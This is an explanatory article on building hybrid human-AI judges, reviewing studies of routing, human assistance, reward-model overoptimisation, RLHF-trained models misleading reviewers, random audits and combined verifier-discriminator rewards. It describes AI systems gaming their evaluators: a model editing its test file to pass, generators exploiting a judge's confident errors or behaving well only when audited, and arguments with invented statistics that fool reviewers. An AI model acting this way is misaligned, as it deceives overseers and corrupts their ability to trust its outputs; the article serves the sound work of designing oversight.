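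Shi and colleagues tested routers, not the rule that rejects an output if either judge objects, but their counts show what that rule would have done. Compared with Sonnet alone, it would have blocked 48 more unsafe tasks and 15 more safe ones, or about three more unsafe tasks for each additional safe one. With Gemini in place of Sonnet, it would have blocked 20 more unsafe tasks and 14 more safe ones. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common unsafe tasks are and how much worse it is to carry one out than to refuse a safe one.

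When the task was to judge deception, people's corrections often went the other way. In one set of examples, an AI trading agent received an insider tip, bought shares and then reported to its manager. Sonnet wrongly called 31 honest reports deceptive that people judged correctly, while people wrongly called only two honest reports deceptive that Sonnet judged correctly. Sonnet also caught four deceptive reports that people missed, and people caught none that Sonnet missed. In these examples, adding people to a mixed evaluator could help it avoid punishing honest reports, but not find more deceptive ones.

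### How assistance removed the corrections

Both kinds of assistance were adapted from those in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. In the first, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers in random order, with reasons but without showing its confidence. In the second, Gemini divided the task into smaller questions, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

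The overall accuracy of the human vote barely changed, going from 62.5% to 61.7% with Sonnet's candidates and to 64.5% with Gemini's smaller questions. But on the items that the assisting model got wrong, human accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with Sonnet's candidates and from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's smaller questions. On the items that the model got right, human accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 points with Gemini.

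This matters more to a mixed evaluator than the overall figure does. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of items, so the share that people could correct was

without assistance: 34.7% × 36.7% = 12.7%

with Sonnet's candidates: 34.7% × 20.6% = 7.1%

The accuracy of an oracle choosing between Sonnet and the assisted people would therefore fall from 78.0% to 72.4%, although the people's own accuracy dropped by less than a percentage point.

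One item shows how this could happen. A user asked which statement about eating disorders matched their demographic group, and an assistant answered "statistically less likely", which presumed the user was male. When asked directly, the assistant said it had no information about the user's gender. The correct label was "deceptive", and all three unassisted raters chose it. Sonnet's preferred answer was that the second message was truthful, and its alternative was the correct one. Two of the three people who saw both answers chose the wrong one.

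This happened often on the deception dataset that contains this item. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another of its candidates was correct, only 11% of the responses that picked a listed candidate picked the correct one. People couldn't see which answer Sonnet ranked first, so they weren't following its ranking. They may have found its reasons for the wrong answer more persuasive, or preferred the same wrong answer for their own reasons.

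Gemini's smaller questions also left people little to do beyond reviewing its answers. On a dataset about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the questions and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions. On detailed plans for household robots, the share of unsafe plans that people recognised fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's candidates and to 84.9% with Gemini's smaller questions.

Whether people judge before or after seeing the machine's judgement may matter. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people judged first, and they kept 80% of their correct objections. Shi and colleagues suggest testing this order, along with assistance that shows evidence but withholds the verdict.

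### How far to trust the comparison

Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational. They collected the data for each condition in a separate study between 23 July and 22 August 2026, and their records don't show that they assigned people to conditions at random. Some groups were very small, including the 11 people who judged the household-robot items without assistance. Part of the difference on those items could therefore come from who happened to take part.

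The experiment also can't separate the effect of the kind of assistance from the effect of the model that provided it, because only Sonnet offered candidates and only Gemini divided tasks. On factual questions, neither assistant could search the web, although the models did use search when the researchers measured the models' own accuracy. The lack of search probably explains much of the 26-point fall in human accuracy on one factual dataset when people saw Sonnet's candidates.

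Two problems with the data nearly reversed some of the results. An earlier batch of ratings had no label for assistance, so the software counted all of it as unassisted. On one dataset, this gave the unassisted vote about seven people per item and the assisted vote about three, and larger groups vote more accurately. On another dataset, a program that read the answers discarded 25.8% of unassisted responses because of their format, but only 0.08% of responses from people who worked with Gemini. The researchers corrected both problems and warned others who run similar experiments about them.

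Some of the reference answers are also debatable. In the dataset of preferred replies, raters didn't see the earlier conversation, which the original user had seen, so a rater who disagreed with that user wasn't necessarily wrong. The researchers have not released the human ratings, which makes the results hard to check. The study had no ethics review or explicit consent procedure, and the researchers list both omissions as limitations.

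### Routers that trusted the wrong answers

To test routing, Shi and colleagues compared 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and pair of judges. For each combination, they chose the routing rule that did best on the test items, which biased the comparison in favor of routing. Routing still scored an average of 0.3 points below the better single judge.

That comparison is demanding because the better judge was sometimes the AI and sometimes the people, and nobody would know in advance which. Across all held-out items, the best rule for routing between Sonnet and unassisted people was right 68.0% of the time, slightly better than Sonnet alone at 67.0%. An oracle would have reached 79.1%, so the rule gained about one of the 12 percentage points available.

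Two routers chose between human and machine judges. One was a rule that compared how consistent each judge was, and the other was a language model that chose a judge after reading the question. On the three datasets most relevant to safety, which covered unsafe plans, deception and sabotage, about 59% of the available human corrections were missed by both routers. On the other five datasets, only 3% or 4% were missed by both.

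The consistency rule failed because the models often gave the same wrong answer every time. On unsafe household tasks, there were 39 cases in which people were right but Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times. The rule broke ties in the AI's favour, so even three people who agreed couldn't overrule the AI. Another rule, fitted to past results, chose Gemini for every item and missed all 418 corrections that people could have made.

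Rescaling the models' confidence improved its calibration on average over all the datasets, but large errors remained within each one. A threshold that is right on average can therefore still send people too many items from one task and too few from another.

### Why fact-checking worked better

The three routing experiments differed most in how people compared with the AI on the items where it was unsure.

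| Study | People alone | AI alone | Routing to unassisted people | People compared with the AI where it was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.3% | Better (71.3% against 60.5%) |
| *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% | Worse (28.4% against 37.7%) |
| Shi and colleagues, held-out items with Sonnet | 64.6% | 67.0% | 68.0% | Better on some datasets, worse on others |

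Shi and colleagues found the clearest contrast between cultural questions and reasoning puzzles. They looked at items where Sonnet's confidence was low, meaning that no more than three of its five answers agreed, and where either Sonnet or the people were right, but not both. Among these items, people were right on 33 cultural questions and Sonnet on 17, while Sonnet was right on 17 reasoning puzzles and people on 11. Low confidence was therefore a good reason to ask a person about the cultural questions, but a bad reason to ask one about the puzzles.

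Jain and colleagues built an AI rater specifically for their one task. Its confidence came from 50 attempts at the same kind of question, so a given level of confidence meant roughly the same thing throughout. People could also search the web, which probably helped most when the AI had searched badly or misread what it found. People had no comparable way to look up whether an AI agent was secretly sabotaging its work.

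Search also lets an AI give people new information, such as a quotation from the web, whose relevance they can judge. People can independently check much less of an AI's reasons for its own answer. Shi and colleagues' assistants offered reasons and suggested answers, while the assistance that worked for Jain and colleagues offered only sources.

AIs made confident mistakes on both kinds of task. By the earlier calculation, more than half of the fact-checking AI's errors were above the routing threshold. Routing still helped because people did well on the cases where the AI was uncertain. Having people check a random sample of confident verdicts would show how common such mistakes are, although it would catch only a small share of them.

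The broader literature fits this explanation. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combining them improved accuracy when people were better than the AI and reduced it when the AI was better. Routing can avoid this loss if it finds the items on which people are better, even when the AI is better overall. Jain and colleagues' router did this, but most later routers didn't.

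Vaccaro and colleagues' average covers many tasks and older AI systems, so it doesn't predict how well a particular mixed evaluator will do. The AI raters in the later studies are also becoming outdated. The fact-checker used a 2024 model, and as models improve, people may beat them on fewer items or on different ones.

### A plan for hybrid judges

Rishub Jain led all three of these routing projects, so they aren't independent replications. But he has also published results that count against his own approach. In 2026 he left Google DeepMind and started Sampura Research, a nonprofit that aims to build hybrid judges from people and AI systems. His co-founder, Joshua Jacob, also worked at Google and co-wrote the safety study with him. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has given or pledged Sampura about $11 million.

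Sampura plans to spend the first six months building better judges. It plans a public leaderboard comparing hybrid judges with people alone and AI systems alone, to find out where human input is most valuable. It hopes AI companies will later use the judges to train, evaluate and monitor their models. It also intends to work on the instructions that judges apply, because even a perfect judge will reward bad behaviour if its instructions are wrong or incomplete.

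One design Jain and Jacob are considering would ask a person when the AI judge is unsure. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that this may not be enough on its own, because Sonnet gave the same verdict every time on many of the unsafe plans it accepted. Jain also expects that a model will be less likely to learn to evade its judge if people take part from the beginning. None of the three studies tested this, because none trained a model on the judge's verdicts. Jain and Jacob accept that AI may be the best judge of AI, but they want to test what people can add before anyone concludes that people add nothing.

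Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, questions the emphasis on general benchmarks. She wants evaluations that fit the ways people use AI, and compares this to medicine, where a drug is tested for a specific illness, dose and type of patient rather than declared safe in general.

Shi and colleagues' figures support part of her objection. With Sonnet's candidates, human accuracy rose by more than 30 points on a dataset about bias and fell by 26 points on one about facts, while the average over all eight datasets barely changed. A developer who saw only the average would learn almost nothing about either use. Sampura could partly answer this objection by reporting each task separately, as Shi and colleagues did, but it would still have to choose tasks that resemble real use. The fact-checking study is a better model for that than the safety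 study because its sentences came from answers to real users.

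## What happens when a generator is trained against a mixed evaluator

The best mixed evaluator in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study was right 91% of the time, but the sentences it judged didn't come from a generator trained against it. Such training changes the sentences an evaluator has to judge. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of good answers and 5% of bad ones, and the bad answers it accepts share a trick, such as an invented reference. The generator can earn a reward with either an honest answer or the trick on questions it can answer, but only with the trick on questions it can't. Training therefore makes the trick more common, probably starting with the hardest questions, and the judge's accuracy falls even though the judge hasn't changed.

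This can happen to a learned human model, to the people themselves, and to the rule that decides whose verdict counts.

### Where a learned human model has few labels

A generator trained against a learned model of human judgment can move towards outputs that the model scores highly only because its training data had no labels to correct those scores. RORem's discriminator misjudged other systems' failures for the same reason, although those systems hadn't trained against it.

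In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people, because human labels would have cost too much. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those pairs. Finally, they optimised a language model's answers against a small reward model and scored the results with the gold model.

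They optimised either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which says how far the distribution of answers has moved from where it started. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score follows these curves:

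best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α sets the initial gain and β sets how fast over-optimisation cancels it. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, picking the best of 1,400 answers raises the gold score by 1.25, but picking the best of 60,000 raises it by only 1.16. The small model's own score keeps rising, so a developer who watches only that score would miss the decline. The researchers proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on 60,000.

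Some of the shortfall is ordinary selection error. If the small model's score is the gold score plus random noise of equal variance, half of the apparent gain is luck. But under Gao and colleagues' assumptions, this kind of noise slows the true gain without reversing it, so the fall in the gold score must come from a more extreme kind of noise or from systematic errors in the small model.

Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same labels four times was no better than training on them once, but four times as many labels helped substantially. A penalty for moving away from the starting model, a common safeguard, had the same effect as stopping early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

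Many later methods train a language model directly on a fixed set of comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods also over-optimise, and that the reinforcement-learning formula fits the effect well when GPT-4's preferences are used to measure quality. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

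How much do more labels help? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit for an idealised case in which the quality of answers follows a bell curve:

gain in true quality ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence that training allows, σ is the standard deviation of quality, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With σ = 1, p = 0.01 and M = 100,000, the logarithm is 7.6 and the limit is 3.90. Increasing K beyond 7.6 can't raise the limit, and ten times as many comparisons raise it only to 4.45.

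The growth is slow because the problem resembles picking the best of many random draws. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 averages only about 3.9. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the data contain no information about the quality of any others.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For each reward model, they took the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest model, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak score, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is better established than its exact shape.

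In the theory, researchers choose the pairs without knowing anything about the answers' quality, and in the experiment all the answers came from the starting model. Live judges could instead label the generator's latest outputs, including those its current reward model overrates. The limit doesn't cover that case. Aouad and colleagues leave it to future work, along with tests on real human preferences and on a generator whose weights change.

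### Outputs that look right to people

Unlike a gold model, which is correct by definition, people make mistakes that a generator can also learn to exploit. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. A model of human judgement provided the reward for answers. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because reviewers in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

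People judged the outputs only before and after training. The researchers sampled 250 questions per task. They recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten engineering and computer science students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. Correctness barely changed after training, but people approved more outputs and caught fewer of the wrong ones.

| Task | Reward in training | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
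|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Model of judgements on this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Model of general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and some cited invented statistics that reviewers found convincing. The wrong programs were harder to read, so reviewers depended more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. Reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (an average of 558 seconds, compared with 540), so lack of effort doesn't explain the errors.

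These figures may be weak evidence about normal training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they fixed the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

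Their criticism is more about the training setup than the reviewers' ratings. If the ratings are sound, a generator that exploits a faulty substitute for human judges can also learn to fool real people, even though nobody rated its outputs during training. How often this happens in ordinary training is still an open question.

The danger for a mixed evaluator is that people stop objecting to the very outputs they were added to catch. In the programming figures, reviewers missed 29.6% of wrong programs before the generator was trained and 47.9% after. Suppose an independent machine judge misses 20%, and the evaluator rejects a program if either judge objects. The share of wrong programs accepted then rises from 5.9% to 9.6%. This assumes the machine judge gets no worse, which is optimistic if the generator trains against it too.

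A second machine judge may not help either. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activations, and it did little better than chance on the programs in their study. A similar detector had been almost perfect on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code.

### Confident mistakes under routing

Under the routing rule that Jain and colleagues tested, people saw only the 15% or so of sentences on which the machine was unsure. If a generator trained on the result, the average reward for a wrong output would be

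chance that the machine confidently accepts it + (chance that the machine is unsure × chance that people then miss it)

Suppose people catch 70% of the wrong outputs they see. A wrong output then gets an average reward of 0.3 if the machine is always unsure about it, and 1 if the machine confidently accepts it. If people accept 70% of the honest outputs that leave the machine unsure, those outputs get an average reward of 0.7, which is also less than a wrong output gets when the machine confidently accepts it.

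Without people, a machine that accepts anything it considers more likely right than wrong would give a reward of 1 both to mistakes it scores as almost certainly right and to mistakes it scores as only probably right, so training would not favor either kind. Routing the uncertain cases to people makes training favor the mistakes the machine accepts with confidence, because people never see them. This pressure grows as people get better at catching the uncertain mistakes.

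The generator doesn't need to create such mistakes, because they already exist. Shi and colleagues asked Sonnet to state its confidence in each answer. When they compared a right answer with a wrong one, the right one had the higher confidence about 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. No generator had trained against Sonnet's confidence, so such training can't explain the shortfall from 100%.

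A generator that exploits the machine judge could also appear to be improving. As its wrong outputs became more convincing to the machine, the machine would send fewer cases to people, costs would fall, and people might remain accurate on the cases they still received. Retraining the machine on their verdicts wouldn't necessarily help, because people would label only the cases the machine was unsure about. Neither routing study trained a generator, so this argument rests on the reward formula alone.

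### Random audits

One remedy is for people to check a random sample of all outputs, including those the machine confidently accepts. The sample size needed depends on the penalty for a failed check.

Suppose a bad output earns 1 if nobody catches it and −P if an auditor does, while an honest output earns 0.8. If people audit 5% of outputs and recognise 80% of the bad ones they see, they catch 0.05 × 0.80 = 4% of all bad outputs. The average reward for a bad output is then

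0.96 × 1 − 0.04 × P

Honesty pays better if 0.8 is greater than 0.96 − 0.04P, which means that P has to exceed 4. In general,

P > (extra reward for cheating / chance of catching it) − 1

| Share audited | Bad outputs recognised in an audit | Chance of catching a bad output | Penalty P must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 4% | 4 |
| 5% | 40% | 2% | 9 |
| 1% | 80% | 0.8% | 24 |
| 25% | 80% | 20% | 0 |

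If the generator learned to persuade auditors, so that they recognised only 40% of its bad outputs, a penalty of either 5 or 8 would therefore no longer be enough. If auditors can't recognise some kind of failure at all, no penalty deters it. If they wrongly penalise 10% of the honest outputs they check, the average reward for honesty falls to 0.796 − 0.005P, and P has to exceed about 4.7.

The calculation compares average rewards, but a generator learns from batches of answers. A common form of reinforcement learning compares several answers to the same prompt and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. With eight answers per prompt and a 5% audit rate, about 66% of groups contain no audited answer (0.95⁸), and in those groups a cheating answer still earns 1 while an honest one earns 0.8. Training therefore has to correct cheating through rare, large penalties. Cutting the audit rate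 and raising the penalty to match keeps the average the same but makes training noisier.

Audits, like Christiano's occasional checks, also depend on the generator being unable to tell which outputs people will check. If it could tell, it could learn to behave well only when that affected its reward. When it can't tell, audits also supply labels for the machine judge's confident mistakes, which routing hides, and developers can retrain the judge on them.

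### A verifier and a discriminator in one reward

*Right in the Right Way*, by Damani and colleagues, comes closest to testing what happens when a model is trained against a combined judge. The judge combines a discriminator trained on demonstrations with a verifier, an automatic check such as a set of tests that a program must pass. In most of the tasks the demonstrations come from people, but people never judge the model's outputs during training.

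The verifier acts as a gate:

reward = (1 if the output passes the verifier, otherwise 0) × discriminator's score

An output that passes earns its discriminator score, say 0.3, while one that fails earns 0 even if the discriminator gives it 0.9. Adding the two signals would instead give these outputs rewards of 1.3 and 0.9. Damani and colleagues used the plain discriminator score D, which lies between 0 and 1, partly because some alternatives can turn negative. With log(D / (1 − D)), a correct output that scores 0.2 would earn −1.39, less than the 0 a wrong output earns.

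The discriminator trains only on outputs that pass the verifier, because its score matters only for those. Otherwise, it could use its capacity to recognise wrong answers, which the verifier already rejects.

Two further measures keep training stable. The discriminator trains on model outputs drawn equally from two replay buffers, one holding the most recent outputs and the other a roughly random sample of all outputs so far. This makes the discriminator less likely to forget how to detect an old trick, which the model could otherwise reuse. The discriminator also stops updating whenever its accuracy on the latest batch reaches 80%.

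An earlier failure shows why this kind of limit is useful. When Li and colleagues trained their dialogue system only on a discriminator's score, training broke down after a few hours. Once the discriminator could recognise nearly every generated reply, the system could learn from its low scores that its replies were bad, but not what a good reply would look like. They fixed this by also training the system on human replies.

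Damani and colleagues compared their method with verifier-only training on three tasks. In the first, a model repaired faulty programs, with 22,000 human fixes as demonstrations. The combined reward raised the share of correct repairs from 50% to 65%. Verifier-only training was about as accurate, but it taught the model to rewrite programs from scratch despite instructions not to. With the discriminator, the model's edits were close in size to human edits.

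For stories, the "verifier" was a language model that compared each story with a human-written one. Training on the combined reward raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, as judged by a different language model. Stories from verifier-only training won slightly more often, but over half of them had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of the human ones.

The third task tested cheating directly. A model had to solve arithmetic puzzles and return both its solution and the file that tested it, so it could pass by changing the test. Verifier-only training taught it to change the test, and in a further comparison it cheated more than 96% of the time, even with penalties for moving away from the starting model. With the combined reward, it cheated 1% of the time, and its true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Cheating appeared around the 30th training step but soon declined,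 probably because the discriminator had learned to recognise it.

This is good evidence that a judge with two parts can be harder to exploit than one. It also favours multiplying the scores over adding them, because when Damani and colleagues added the two signals, the model still earned a substantial reward by exploiting the judge. On program repair, the choice made little difference.

The result that bears most directly on gaming a judge involved no human demonstrations. The demonstrations for the puzzles came from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and 10% of them cheated. If the model being trained cheats 96% of the time, an optimal discriminator scores a cheating output at 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.96), or about 0.09. If the model cheats 10% of the time, the score is 0.5, the same as for an honest output. The discriminator penalises cheating for being more common than in the demonstrations, whether or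 not anyone would consider it wrong, so with human demonstrations it would miss a fault that is as common in people's work as in the model's.

Damani and colleagues also say that they reduced the instability of adversarial training through engineering but didn't eliminate it.

### Whether people make a judge harder to game

Jain expects early human involvement to make a judge harder to evade. The best argument for this is that people and machines make partly different mistakes, so if either can reject an output, fewer tricks will get past both. People can also object to a kind of failure that nobody has labelled before, which a frozen model of their judgement may miss.

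A generator may still succeed with fewer tricks, because training can make a rare success common. Suppose one output in 100 fools the machine, and one in 20 of those also fools people, so that one output in 2,000 fools both. Damani and colleagues' training runs produced 1,024 outputs per step. At that rate, about ten outputs per step would fool the machine, and about one every two steps would fool both. The people would delay the discovery only briefly. They would help much more if outputs that fooled both were so rare that training never found one, or so different from each other that rewarding one didn't make the next more likely.

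The benefit also depends on keeping the two kinds of judge independent. Shi and colleagues found that people who saw a model's suggestions corrected fewer of its mistakes. If the human judge accepts the machine's reasoning, a generator that fools the machine is more likely to fool the person too. The benefit also requires a combining rule that lets people's objections change the verdict, which routing and weighted averages often don't.

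Cost limits how much of the generator's output people can check. One pass through the program-repair data would produce about 176,000 outputs. At ten minutes each, the time limit Wen and colleagues set for programs, checking them all would take over 29,000 hours. Checking 5% would take about 1,470 hours, which a company could afford but most academic groups probably couldn't.

None of these experiments tests Jain's expectation, because none trained a generator on live human judgements combined with a machine's. HumanGAN trained on live human judgements but had no machine judge, and its tendency to collapse shows that an all-human judge has weaknesses too.

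A direct test would train one copy of a generator against a machine judge alone and another against the same machine combined with live human verdicts. The machine-only judge should be retrained on an equal number of human labels, because otherwise any advantage might come from the extra labels rather than from the live verdicts. Researchers would count the failures in both generators' outputs after the same amount of optimisation, using either a separate panel with more time or a task with known answers. They would have to keep training well past the point where the scores first look good, since in Gao and colleagues' experiments true quality rose at first and fell only later.
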